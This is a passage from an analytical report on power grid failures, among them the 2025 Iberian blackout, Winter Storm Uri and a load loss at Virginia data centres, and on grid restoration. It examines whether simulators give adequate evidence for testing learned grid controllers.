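
Connecting a second, identical line beside the first has a similar effect. Each line now carries 500 MW, and together they produce a surplus of about 26 megavars, where the single line had absorbed 130. The grid gains more than 150 megavars while moving the same amount of power. Operators therefore often disconnect lines when demand is low. They also connect shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. The reactors have to be close to the problem because reactive power travels poorly over long distances.

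### Two oscillations and their remedies

On the morning of the blackout, 28 April 2025, wind and solar plants, mostly in the south-west, were producing about 70 per cent of Spain's power. Spanish rules had them run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Only ten conventional plants were adjusting voltage continuously, few of them in the south-west. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had also disconnected many lines to keep voltage down. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, calculates that about 35 per cent of the 400-kilovolt network in the centre and south was out of service at 9:00, mostly for that reason. The power companies Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned his study.

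At 12:03, voltage and power flows began to swing about 0.6 times a second. The operator's own account, Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), traces the swings to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz, probably to a fault in its controls. Following a protocol agreed with their French counterparts, operators reconnected 400-kilovolt lines to tie the grid together more tightly, cut exports to France by 800 MW and set the direct-current link to France to a constant 1,000 MW. The swings had lowered the average voltage, so the operators also disconnected shunt reactors.

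At 12:19 a slower oscillation followed, with generators in Spain and Portugal swinging against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds. Operators connected more lines, cut exports to France again and reduced exports to Portugal by 545 MW. By 12:22 the swings had died down and voltage was rising.

The remedies, reconnecting lines and cutting exports, had raised the voltage. The reconnected lines produced reactive power and took load off neighbouring lines, which then absorbed less reactive power. The export cuts raised the voltage partly because of a market rule. To reduce output, Red Eléctrica accepts the cheapest offers from anywhere in the country, and most of these came from solar plants in the south. Lower output there reduced the load on lines all the way to France, and the plants themselves absorbed less reactive power.

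ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides on the official investigation, calls the measures "successful in damping the oscillations" and notes that voltage stayed within its operating range. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI and paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, describes them as relatively ineffective because EPRI measured damping close to zero during the oscillations. This is weak evidence against the measures, since damping is bound to be poor while a large oscillation lasts. However, the measures may not have ended the first oscillation, which Red Eléctrica writes stopped once the solar plant had stabilised.

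EPRI also counts more than one hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning. Within one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link. Contingency analysis typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so operators making changes at this rate are soon working from results that no longer match the grid.

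### The last ninety seconds

The times and power losses in the table come from the official investigation. The two reactive power figures come from *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), and the first is an estimate.

| Time | Event | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW | They absorb about 100 megavars less |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants lose 208 MW; net demand on local grids rises by 317 MW | Some transmission lines carry less power |
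| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW | The grid loses 165 megavars of absorption |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW | More absorption is lost |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW | More absorption is lost |
| 12:33:19–12:33:22 | Frequency falls and automatic load shedding disconnects customers | Loads stop absorbing and lines carry less power |
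| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the collapse is complete | |

Overvoltage protection disconnects plants to save equipment from damage. After each disconnection, the grid absorbed less reactive power, so voltage rose further and the next plant came closer to tripping. Some of the protection had the wrong settings and tripped plants at voltages they should have withstood.

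Load shedding worked as designed. It responds to low frequency, which normally means there is too little generation. Here frequency was falling because high voltage had tripped the generators. Disconnecting customers removed loads that absorbed reactive power and reduced the current on the lines, which raised voltage further and made the collapse worse. According to Bialek, however, the investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

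Operators had chosen a constant-power setting for the direct-current link to damp the oscillations, but this also did harm because the link kept exporting power to France while Spain was running short. The protection that opened the alternating-current lines to France stopped the collapse from spreading to the rest of Europe.

### What the investigators could simulate

The official report's Expert Panel had 49 members, including one from Red Eléctrica. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They also showed that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia, although many commentators had assumed that too little inertia was the problem.

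Rouco simulated the state of the grid at 12:30 and calculated how much generation it could lose before voltage went out of control. At the Carmona substation, near Seville, the margin was 1,268 MW. It would have been 2,964 MW if operators had reversed the line and reactor switching of the previous half hour, and 2,758 MW with the plants that ran two days later, including five gas units in Andalusia. The three large trips removed 1,635 MW of generation by the Spanish government committee's count and 2,010 MW by ENTSO-E's. Both totals exceed the actual margin but are smaller than the margins in the two alternative cases.

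This is good evidence that a simulator could represent the coupling between damping and voltage. The effect follows from ordinary circuit equations, although the DC approximation leaves it out. But Rouco ran the calculation after the blackout, when he knew what to look for, and he ran it for companies that had reason to blame the operator's switching. His margins also concern only voltage, so they do not show what the oscillations would have done if the lines had stayed open.

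Reproducing the individual trips is harder. Albustami and Taha point out that a plant's overvoltage relay often measures voltage inside the plant or on the far side of a transformer, whereas standard contingency analysis checks voltage on the transmission grid. When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400-kilovolt side was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the Spanish limit of 435. Checking only the transmission voltage would have revealed no problem. Cascade simulation tools mostly model failures that spread through overloaded lines, and no line was overloaded. A full dynamic simulation could reproduce the trips if it included the relays, but it would need a separate run for every event and every setting.

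Albustami and Taha therefore developed a faster method, which estimates how close each relay is to tripping. They tested it on four benchmark grids and on a 2,000-bus grid set up to reproduce the Iberian mechanism. It flagged every event that caused a further trip in the period it covered, and it never classified a plant as safe when that plant went on to trip. They checked these results against a more detailed simulator, which verifies the method but does not validate it against a real grid. They also knew from the blackout which mechanism to include.

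Too many records are missing for anyone to replay the whole collapse as fully as engineers replayed the first part of the 1996 outage. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the Panel as saying that it could not establish why some plants tripped because their owners had no fault recordings. Some clocks were not accurate enough to put the events in order, and the published sequence may omit some trips. An engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* says that the investigators used a realistic model to fill gaps in the data. That is reasonable in an investigation, but it limits how far others can use the reconstruction to validate a simulator, because part of the reconstruction was itself simulated.

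### Was the voltage rise unexpected?

In his paper, Bialek attributes the blackout to an "unexpected interaction" between oscillations and voltage stability. In his lecture slides, *Iberian blackout*, he writes that the rise in voltage was "NOT unexpected" and calls the interactions "overlooked". The two statements are compatible. Engineers know that connecting lines raises voltage, and Red Eléctrica's report describes this effect for each of its measures. But people seem to have missed that the combined rise could start a cascade of trips while transmission voltages were still within limits.

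There had been warnings. On 22 April, voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes and passed 440 kilovolts in places, causing protection systems to disconnect some grid users. At about 11:05 on the day of the blackout, two railway transformers tripped during a fast rise in voltage, although the transmission grid was within its limits. In its report, Red Eléctrica describes this as a possible prelude to what came later, but concludes that at 12:00 there were no signs from which anyone could have predicted the collapse. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, says that the conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable".

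According to Power Technology, Red Eléctrica's operations chief said that its calculations had shown enough voltage control for that day, and that there would have been no blackout if conventional plants had done their job. The Panel did find that several large generators had provided the required reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time. But one of the two plants scheduled to control voltage in the south-west had withdrawn the night before, and EPRI notes that Red Eléctrica did not replace it. Operators later ordered a gas plant in Andalusia to start, but it could not be ready before 14:00.

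It is unclear whether anyone had simulated the damping protocol on a grid with so little voltage control. EPRI found no public information on what Red Eléctrica's control-room tools predicted or which line reconnections its day-ahead studies covered. The Spanish regulator has since opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the large power companies, so most of those who have published detailed accounts have an interest in how these questions are answered.

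Red Eléctrica (2025) also argued that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". This is true, but it is as much evidence of a weakness in the criterion as an excuse for the operator. The dangerous steps on 28 April included reconnecting lines and reducing exports, neither of which is the loss of a component. A developer could test a controller against every possible loss of one, two or three components without testing either of these steps. EPRI suggests adding new kinds of contingency, such as an oscillation deliberately introduced into the simulation.

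A learned controller could easily have made the same choices, for example if its score rewarded damping and penalised transmission voltages above 435 kilovolts. According to Bialek, Spanish voltages stayed below that limit until 12:33:18, so the controller would have received no penalty for high voltage until six seconds before the blackout.

### Winter Storm Uri

In Texas in February 2021, the failure spread through the natural gas industry. Most of the state's power plants burn gas, and many of the wells, compressors and processing plants that supply it run on electricity.

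That November, FERC and NERC staff published a joint report on the outages. In Texas and neighbouring states, 1,045 generating units failed, ran at reduced output or did not start. Frozen equipment caused 44 per cent of these problems, and fuel supply issues, mostly gas shortages, caused 31 per cent. In the area run by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, an average of about 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for over four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, protection systems could have tripped many more generators. Operators ordered power cuts that reached 20,000 MW, which probably prevented a complete grid collapse.

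Some of the cuts also disconnected gas facilities. Most of these had not registered as critical customers, so the utilities had no reason to spare them. Less gas then reached the power plants, which increased the shortage of electricity. If every megawatt of cuts removes the fuel for another g megawatts of generation, an initial shortage S requires total cuts of

S(1 + g + g² + …) = S/(1 − g).

If g, the generation lost for each megawatt of load cut, is 0.1, a shortage of 10,000 MW requires about 11,100 MW of cuts, compared with 20,000 MW if g is 0.5. The real value would have depended on which customers each utility disconnected, and utilities could have lowered it by keeping gas facilities connected.

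The feedback contributed to the disaster but was not its main cause. The joint report attributes about 43 per cent of the fall in gas production to freezing and bad weather, and about 22 per cent to loss of power. That 22 per cent includes outages from lines the storm brought down as well as deliberate cuts, so load shedding accounted for only part of it.

The planning assumptions were also too mild. The extreme case in ERCOT's assessment for that winter assumed peak demand of about 67,000 MW and plant outages of about 14,000 MW. ERCOT later estimated that demand would have reached nearly 77,000 MW without the power cuts, and actual outages were more than twice the assumed amount. A developer who took test conditions from the assessment would have had no case as severe as the storm.

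Engineers already knew about the grid's dependence on gas. After a cold spell in Texas in 2011, FERC and NERC had described how power cuts affected gas production. Grid simulators usually take each plant's available output as an input, so they leave out the gas network, but engineers can model the two together. Even a rough model would have shown that power cuts could reduce the gas supply to power plants and so lead to more cuts. To find out where this could happen, planners needed a list of the circuits that supplied gas facilities, but such lists mostly didn't exist.

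### Data centres that left the grid

On 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Protection equipment disconnected the line. Automatic reclosing then tried several times to reconnect it, because most faults on overhead lines are temporary, but this one was permanent. According to NERC's incident review, published in January 2025, six faults occurred in 82 seconds. Each briefly lowered the voltage nearby, and the protection equipment cleared them all correctly.

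The nearby data centres had backup power supplies that can carry computers through a short dip in voltage. Many of these supplies count the dips and, after three within a minute, typically transfer the load to backup power until someone resets them by hand. These transfers removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. Frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 hertz, and voltage reached 7 per cent above nominal before operators disconnected capacitors to lower it.

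Reclosing and the data centres' backup supplies both worked as designed, but together they caused a loss of demand that grid operators had not anticipated. Planners routinely study the sudden loss of 1,500 MW of generation, but NERC found that they had not planned for losing that much demand at once. The composite load model used in western replays was not built to count voltage dips. Adding a counter would be simple, but grid planners did not have the settings, which belong to the data centres' owners.

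The grid coped easily with this event. A larger loss of demand on a day when voltage was already high would be more dangerous, because lines would suddenly carry less current and absorb less reactive power. Load shedding did harm in Spain for the same reason.

### Missing models and missing tests

The Brazilian blackout of August 2023 had a different cause. Engineers had relied on a simulator for this kind of event, but its results were wrong. EPRI says inaccurate models of inverter-based plants left operators unaware of the risk they were running. When a single 500-kilovolt line tripped, about 30 million people lost power.

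In Sri Lanka in February 2025, a long fault on a local network lowered the voltage, and protection on rooftop solar panels disconnected them across the country. This protection is meant to stop panels from feeding a line that the grid has disconnected. The whole country, 22 million people, lost power. To find out why, the grid owner went door to door collecting logs from thousands of inverters. Planners could in principle have modelled this protection, but without those logs they had little to base a model on.

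ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line, an ordinary N-1 event. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the grid fell unexpectedly and lines began to overload. Standard software can calculate the combined effects of the two losses if someone includes both in the same case.

These cases support the third premise, because the published studies for Spain, Texas and Virginia left out the harmful coupling. But the premise needs an important correction, because engineers could have modelled the coupling with existing methods. This helps the case for simulation, since engineers who know about a coupling can add it to the simulator and train a controller on thousands of variations of it. ENTSO-E says that the technical remedies for the Iberian blackout are already available. In Texas, however, knowing about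 the coupling did not prevent a second disaster ten years after the first report.

Investigations also give a one-sided sample, because defence schemes that work rarely get a full investigation. EPRI mentions one such success in Sweden in 2022, when a fault lasted seven seconds and an automatic scheme helped to prevent a collapse by switching 35 reactors and capacitors in quick succession. The cases here therefore show that protective actions can do serious harm through paths that studies left out, but not how often they do.

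Developers could test for such harm more systematically. There are millions of possible pairs of component losses, but an operator may have only a few dozen emergency procedures and automatic schemes. Testing 30 of them against 20 kinds of stress, such as high voltage or a gas shortage, would mean 600 combinations, few enough for engineers to study each in detail. Such a test would probably have included the damping protocol on a grid short of voltage control. It would not have found the data centres' dip counters unless someone had first asked the owners how their backup supplies worked.

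## How operators act in emergencies and restart a dead grid

People carry out most emergency procedures, so a simulator that omits these people or represents them badly can give misleading results about any controller that has to work with them. The fourth premise of the argument against simulated evidence is that operators depart from the procedures a simulator assumes they follow. Field studies support this premise, but many of the departures they describe helped to save the situation.

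### Inside a control room

*High Reliability Management* reports on Schulman and Roe's study of the control room at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's transmission grid. They observed operators at work and interviewed them from the electricity crisis of 2001 until 2006.

*A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* (2017), which draws on this research, contrasts grid operators with the staff of a nuclear plant. The plant's staff keep its output steady by keeping its inputs steady and following standard procedures. Grid operators cannot control the weather, distant fires or customers' demand, so they keep the grid steady by constantly changing what they do. The article describes four modes of work.

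| Mode | Conditions | What operators do |
|---|---|---|
| Just-in-case | Routine, with many options | Explore options in advance |
| Just-in-time | Unstable | Invent options and improvise |
| Just-for-now | Unstable, with few options left | Apply quick fixes at high risk |
| Just-this-way | Emergency, with options nearly gone | Impose one plan on everyone connected to the grid |

A written emergency procedure corresponds most closely to the last mode, by which time operators may have been in difficulty for a while. According to the article, operators are in crisis once they run short of options, while the public's crisis begins when service stops. A simulated emergency that begins with the first line trip may therefore give operators reserves and switching options that real operators would already have used.

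Operators also think differently during recovery than in normal operation. In a recovery exercise that the researchers watched, operators applied basic design principles to single pieces of equipment, and a shift manager recalled never having "stared so hard at such a small piece" of line. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, line crews, switching staff and dispatchers largely organised the return of supply themselves. The director of the utility's distribution unit said the supervisors had mainly kept out of the way. The public often does not see setbacks during such work, and senior managers may hear of them only afterwards, so outage records will miss many of them too.

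The article limits its claims to control rooms that must meet legal reliability standards, and it does not say that skilled operators are enough to keep a grid running. The operators' accounts may also be biased, since operators have reason to describe their own improvisation favourably.

### Improvised repairs in lower Manhattan

The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed two substations in lower Manhattan. The local utility, Con Edison, had to restore power without them, and its first goal was to reopen the New York Stock Exchange on Monday 17 September. According to ENR's *Disaster Spawned Opportunity to Vastly Improve Utilities in Area*, technicians ran 36 miles of 13-kilovolt cable around both sides of the attack site to the areas without power. To save time, they laid the cable in the streets and buried it only at intersections, where emergency vehicles had to cross. Power was back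 by 6 a.m. that Monday. EC&M's *Con Edison Completes Restoration Effort in Lower Manhattan* adds that crews also cut the damaged cables off from the rest of the grid and brought in temporary generators, some too small for the buildings they supplied.

Con Edison's engineers restored power by building new lines, an action that would not have been available in any grid simulator. A simulator contains a fixed set of lines, which a controller can open or close. A learned controller can choose only among the actions available in its simulator during training.

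Mendonça and Wallace (2015), in *Factors underlying organizational resilience*, studied this restoration using logs of the power system's behaviour and extensive interviews with staff at several levels of the organisation. The logs are valuable because they do not depend on memory. Earlier work by the same group had to rely on weaker evidence. Mullaney (2011), in *Ten years after 9/11, infrastructure interdependence still a challenge in US*, reports that Wallace's team reached the site within two weeks, took photographs, copied maps and spoke to officials, but was told to leave a day or so later. The researchers then turned to newspapers.

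*Managing Disruptions to Critical Interdependent Infrastructures*, by Wallace, Mendonça and colleagues, reports that independent coders found 244 disruptions in three months of New York Times coverage, 15 of them to electric power and 19 to water supply. The coders also identified 51 cases in which one infrastructure depended on another or shared a location with it. Some of the responses were improvised. A ferry company put all 24 of its boats into service, some of them as floating ambulances. Transit officials stopped the whole subway after several lines lost power, without knowing exactly how the power had failed.

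Newspapers tend to report disruptions that people noticed, so this method misses problems that engineers fixed quietly. The case is also a famous success, and Wallace credited Con Edison and the telephone company Verizon with "tremendous innovation and improvisation". Researchers are less likely to study a utility whose improvised repair failed, so these studies show that improvisation can rescue a system, but they don't measure how often it does.

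### People in the simulator

Most disturbance simulators do not model human operators. In replay studies, engineers enter the operators' recorded actions as fixed inputs. Leaving operators out is reasonable for the first few seconds after a fault, when they have no time to act. Over half an hour, it omits both their mistakes, such as opening the wrong line, and their helpful actions, such as telephoning a power station and persuading its staff to keep it connected.

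Some cascade simulators, including OPA, represent the operators as an optimal dispatch of the whole grid. This assumes an operator who sees every line, acts at once and can reach every plant, so it leaves out delays, misunderstandings and broken telephone links. It also leaves out some ways operators could save the grid, because the program can choose only the best of the actions built into it.

A third method, common in nuclear safety studies, gives each human action a fixed delay and a fixed chance of error. If a crew has to take ten actions, gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, and makes errors independently, it has about a 90 per cent chance of getting all ten right. But real errors often have a common cause. In August 2003, before the blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, the alarm software in an Ohio control room failed, and operators worked for more than an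 hour without knowing it. Every decision they made in that time rested on the same wrong picture of the grid. The method also cannot represent people who do better than the procedure, because each simulated person can only carry out the listed step or fail to.

The effect on a safety claim can go either way. Let f be the chance that a controller, left alone, would let a disturbance become a blackout, r the chance that operators then rescue the grid, and a the chance that they cause a blackout when the controller has coped. The overall chance is

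P = f(1 − r) + (1 − f)a.

With illustrative values of f = 0.01, r = 0.8 and a = 0.001, P is about 0.003. A simulator without people would give 0.01, more than three times P. Critics of simulation seldom mention that it can overstate risk in this way, which helps the developer's case. But if f were 0.0001, P would be about 0.001, ten times the simulated figure, because nearly all of the risk would come from the operators.

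Researchers have tried to model improvisation directly. In *A cognitive model of improvisation in emergency management*, Mendonça and Wallace (2007) turned a theory of how people improvise into a working program and illustrated it on an emergency. Mendonça (2005) used a case from the World Trade Center response to work out what a computer would need to help people decide when and how to improvise. Both are useful steps, but a program that improvises plausibly does not necessarily predict what a particular crew will do.

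Developers can avoid having to model operators by having real ones use the simulator together with the controller. This gives much better evidence, but the sessions can run only as fast as people can work. A million one-hour sessions, run one after another, would take 114 years, so any claim based on millions of runs relies almost entirely on runs without people.

### When software changes the operators

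Even an accurate model of today's operators may become wrong once a new controller is installed. *Transitioning to Autonomy* (Schulman, 2015) describes how CAISO adopted software in 2004 that chose the cheapest dispatch of power plants every five minutes. According to CAISO's own assessment, the software was meant to reduce how often and how much dispatchers had to use their judgement.

Some early errors were obvious, including an instruction to dispatch 5 million megawatts, about a hundred times the state's record demand. Later errors were harder to detect, and operators could no longer tell why some of the dispatches were made. They worked around this by entering load forecasts they knew were wrong, biased so that the software would produce the dispatch they wanted. The software engineers then used these workarounds to tune the program.

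A simulation that used undistorted forecasts would therefore not have tested the software as operators actually used it. A learned controller could have the same problem. If it were trained on accurate inputs and operators then began to adjust them, its inputs would differ from its training data. Training it on the control room's records instead would mean using forecasts that people had distorted to suit the previous program.

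The second system went further by automating a day-ahead market with 3,000 pricing points and turning contingencies operators had worked out from experience into "if … then" rules. Operators told Schulman it used every available megawatt and left them only their reserves to help with. They also said it took far more of their attention than its designers had promised.

Such changes reduce r in the formula above. Suppose a new controller halves f from 0.01 to 0.005, but leaves operators with less spare capacity and less understanding of what the grid is doing, so r falls from 0.8 to 0.3. P then rises from 0.003 to 0.0045, which means the real risk of a blackout goes up by half even though the controller looks twice as safe in the simulator.

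This evidence is limited because both systems ran electricity markets rather than handling emergencies, and Schulman does not compare the grid's reliability before and after. He thinks automation improves reliability when there are few variables to control, conditions vary little and action has to be fast, but becomes risky when there are many variables and experience matters. The Iberian blackout supports his first point. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that operators switched the voltage-lowering reactors by hand, far too slowly, and that the investigators want automation to replace such interventions. Restarting a grid has most of the features that Schulman thinks make automation risky.

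### Starting the first machines

After a complete collapse, operators first open circuit breakers across the dead grid, so that a restarted generator does not have to supply thousands of customers at once. They then start black-start units, which do not need power from the grid to start. Most are hydro plants, or gas turbines started by a diesel engine or battery. Large steam plants cannot start this way because they need electricity for their own pumps and fans before they can generate any. If a neighbouring grid still has power, operators can also begin restoring power from the border.

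The next task is to energise a line from the black-start unit to a larger plant. In normal operation, hundreds of generators help keep the voltage at the end of a line steady. During restoration there may be only one or two, so energising the same line changes the voltage much more. Engineers measure the strength of the supply by its short-circuit power S, roughly the power that would flow into a fault. An unloaded line that produces Q megavars raises the voltage by a fraction of about Q/S until the generators' controls respond. The 400-kilovolt line used earlier to explain the Iberian voltage rise produces 60 megavars. If S is 10,000 megavolt-amperes, as it might be in a strong grid, the rise is 0.6 per cent. If S is 500, the rise is about 12 per cent, which would take a 400-kilovolt line to 448 kilovolts, above the Spanish limit of 435.

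Closing the breaker also causes a much shorter overvoltage. A voltage wave travels down the line and roughly doubles when it reflects from the open end. If the line still holds a charge of the opposite sign from its last use, the peak can reach about three times the normal value. Surge arresters and special breakers limit these peaks. A power-flow calculation cannot show the peaks because they last for thousandths of a second.

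Transformers cause a further problem. A newly energised transformer draws a distorted current, rich in the second and third harmonics, which are currents at two and three times the grid's frequency. The line and the supply together resonate at about the harmonic

h = √(S/Q).

The strong grid resonates at a harmonic order h of about 13, and the transformer's current contains little at that frequency. In the weak grid, h is 2.9, which is close to the third harmonic, so the distortion can build up into an overvoltage that lasts for seconds. Only an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model represents this effect properly.

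Protection can also fail in a weak island. Many relays detect a fault by its large current, which a few small generators may not be able to produce, so a relay with ordinary settings can miss a real fault. Even a correct relay model in the simulator can mislead the developer if nobody has checked which settings would be in use during a restart.

### Picking up load

Most generators cannot run steadily at very low output, so operators connect load to them in blocks. A common rule limits each block to 5 per cent of the generating capacity already running, but nobody knows exactly how large a block will be.

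In ordinary conditions, fridges, heaters and air conditioners switch on and off at different times. After a long outage, every room is too cold or too warm, so they all switch on together. Engineers call the resulting surge cold load pickup. Suppose a share s of a district's normal load comes from thermostats, and that each of these appliances usually runs for a fraction D of the time. The load on reconnection is then

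R = (1 − s) + s/D

times the normal load. With s = 0.5 and D = 0.25, R is 2.5. In very cold weather D is already higher before the outage, which lowers the ratio but starts from a larger load. Published figures mostly put the sustained surge at two to five times normal load, and it can last from half an hour to several hours. In the first second or so the current is higher still, because a starting motor can draw about six times its running current.

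The consequences depend on the size of the island. If an island has 100 MW of running machines and an inertia constant of 3 seconds, the frequency formula given earlier shows that a 5 MW block makes its frequency fall at 0.4 hertz per second at first. If the block turns out to be 12.5 MW, the frequency falls at 1 hertz per second and would reach 49 hertz, where automatic load shedding starts in Europe, in about a second. Hydro turbines are poor at correcting such a fast fall because the water in the pipe takes time to speed up, so their output drops briefly when the gate opens before it rises.

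Rooftop solar also makes demand uncertain during a restart. Panels stay off when the supply first returns and reconnect after a set delay, so a district can draw its full demand for a few minutes and then much less. A load model fitted to ordinary days would not include the initial surge or the later drop.

To finally join the islands, operators have to match the voltage and frequency on both sides of a breaker and close it when the two voltage waves are almost in step. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, the waves come into step once every ten seconds and stay within 10 degrees of each other for about half a second. Automatic equipment usually times the closing, but operators have to bring the islands' voltages and frequencies close enough first. Closing too early or too late sends a surge of power between the islands that can trip both.

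### The Iberian restart of 2025

The restart of the Spanish and Portuguese grids on 28 and 29 April 2025 tested almost all of these steps. The Spanish government committee's report, La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, gives most of the times below. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a summary of the European investigators' factual report, gives the completion time for Portugal.

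| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grid collapses |
| 12:44 | Voltage arrives in the Basque Country from France |
| 13:04 | Voltage arrives in the south from Morocco |
| 13:07 | First load restored, 31 MW at Irún |
| 14:34 | The supply from Morocco trips and the southern island has to restart |
| 14:46 | All nuclear plants have outside power for their own equipment |
| 15:14 | First thermal unit connects |
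| 17:49–19:53 | Operators join the main Spanish islands |
| 18:36 | Spain sends voltage to Portugal |
| 22:30 | About half of Spanish demand restored |
| 00:22 | Portuguese transmission grid restored |
| 04:00 | All Spanish transmission substations energised |
| 07:00 | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand restored |

Restoring the transmission grid took just under 12 hours in Portugal and about 15 and a half in Spain. Customers in some places waited longer, because a substation can be live before every street it supplies has power. Red Eléctrica (2025) announced at about 5 p.m. that supply was back in parts of ten regions, and parts of Madrid followed about an hour later.

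Spain's restart depended heavily on outside help. The plan relied on hydro plants in seven zones as well as on France and Morocco, but several plants that were required to start on their own could not do so stably. They joined only after voltage had reached them from another island, usually one connected to a neighbouring country. La Moncloa states that this delayed rebuilding the core grid to which everything else had to connect. The public version of the report does not name the plants, so an outside developer cannot build their failures into a simulator or check whether an existing model would have predicted them.

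Portugal began restarting its grid from two plants, the hydroelectric station at Castelo de Bode and the thermal station at Tapada do Outeiro. REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025), a statement the Portuguese grid operator issued that day, describes a very gradual return of consumption, first near the two stations and then further away. *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, reports that operators began with steps of about 5 MW, then moved up to 10 and then 30. Restoring the 5,900 MW of demand that Portugal had lost would have taken almost 200 steps of 30 MW. One of the institute's directors said that recovering too fast can cause further collapses, and that this did happen.

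Lines tripped repeatedly elsewhere too, according to Power Peak Digest. At 21:39, operators tried to connect one of the lines between Galicia and Portugal and found that its breaker was faulty. They needed five hours to bring that line into service.

The control systems that normally run the grid were also unavailable for much of the restoration. Spain's automatic generation control did not restart until 00:06, eleven and a half hours after the collapse, and at first it had only one participant. Red Eléctrica kept a limit on renewable and similar plants until 07:03. A simulator with the usual automatic controls and mix of plants would not have matched the grid that operators were restoring.

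Communications failures caused some of the longest delays in reconnecting customers. Several distribution companies could not operate substations remotely, even after voltage had returned and they had permission to reconnect load, so they had to send crews. They also had trouble contacting those crews, and in some cases the national control centre had trouble reaching the companies' control centres. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that, when presenting the final report, the investigators suggested guaranteeing telecommunications for at least 24 hours during widespread outages. Loss of communications matters more for a learned controller than the accuracy of any load model, because a controller in simulation usually receives every measurement and can operate every breaker. On 28 April, it could have done neither at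 some substations.

All the same, the restart was a success. La Moncloa says that experts in Spain and abroad recognised its speed, and ENTSO-E congratulated both grid operators. The operators succeeded by using plans prepared in advance and partly by working around what failed. Conditions were also favourable, since France and Morocco could supply power, the equipment was mostly undamaged, and the mild weather probably kept cold load pickup modest. The restart is therefore much weaker evidence about restarting an isolated grid after an ice storm.

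### Tests, plans and drills

Utilities test parts of a restart in advance. NERC's standard requires a test of each black-start unit at least once every three years. The unit has to start without outside power, and its owner has to show that it can energise a dead busbar, the set of conductors that connects a substation's lines. If the owner cannot energise a busbar for the test, they can check the breaker's control circuit instead. The test does not have to include a long line, a large transformer, a block of cold load or another island.

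A clean test record is also limited evidence that a unit is reliable. If a unit has passed all ten of its tests over 30 years, the 95 per cent upper bound on its chance of failing the next one is still 26 per cent, by the exact version of the rule of three. Having several units helps, unless they share a fault, such as one in the type of controller they all use.

In 2016, FERC, NERC and the regional reliability bodies reported that the restoration plans of nine utilities and grid operators, which had volunteered for review, were mostly thorough and detailed. A 2017 follow-up concluded that participants could restart the grid without their control-room computers, though more slowly. A further study in 2018 found that some participants had gone beyond the required test by using a black-start unit to start the next generator, and had changed their plans based on what they learned. These reviews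 suggest that the participants are well prepared, but a thorough plan doesn't show how the grid would actually behave during a restart.

T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the investigators similarly recommended black-start tests, preferably every three years or after a major event. They wanted the tests to cover, where possible, how the users of a planned island would behave. According to Digital Substation, a plant should also be tested again after significant changes to its voltage regulator or protection.

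Defenders of simulation can reply that training already covers all of this. North American operators train in restoration every year, and the regional coordinators hold two restoration exercises a year. NERC also requires utilities to verify their restoration plans at least every five years, through simulations, tests or analysis of real events. An instructor can make a black-start unit fail, trip a line twice or cut the telephones without an exact model of any of them. Nearly all the failures in Spain and Portugal were of known kinds, so a good exercise could have included them.

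This is a strong argument for drills but only a partial one for testing a learned controller in simulation. The success of operators who trained on a rough simulator is evidence that it can prepare people. They know the simulator is rough, so when a real island responds differently, they can slow down, connect smaller blocks or ring the power station. A learned controller has no comparable reason to become more careful unless its developers have trained it to detect when the grid isn't behaving like the model and to stop.

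Developers could do that by varying the size of the cold load, the strength of the supply and the availability of communications across simulated restarts. Restoration is in some ways better suited to this than a cascade, because the plan is known in advance, each path has a limited number of switching steps, and there is usually time to simulate the next step in detail before anyone takes it. An EMT model that is too slow to use during a cascade can therefore be practical here.

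Expanded black-start tests could also supply the scarcest kind of evidence. Unlike most extreme conditions, the tests are planned, so engineers can record the simulator's prediction before they close the breaker and then compare it with the measured voltage and frequency. A utility with 15 black-start units that tests each one every three years could collect 20 such comparisons in four years. These would cover only the first stages of a restart, and predictions for the later stages would still depend on extrapolation.

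## Water and drainage models in bursts, low pressure and floods

The two best-known simulators of water networks are free programs from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPANET models the pressurised pipes that carry drinking water to customers, and the Storm Water Management Model (SWMM) models rain running off roofs and streets into drains. Engineers usually calibrate both on ordinary days or moderate storms, so the argument's second premise, that simulators have been checked least in extreme states, may apply to water as well as to power.

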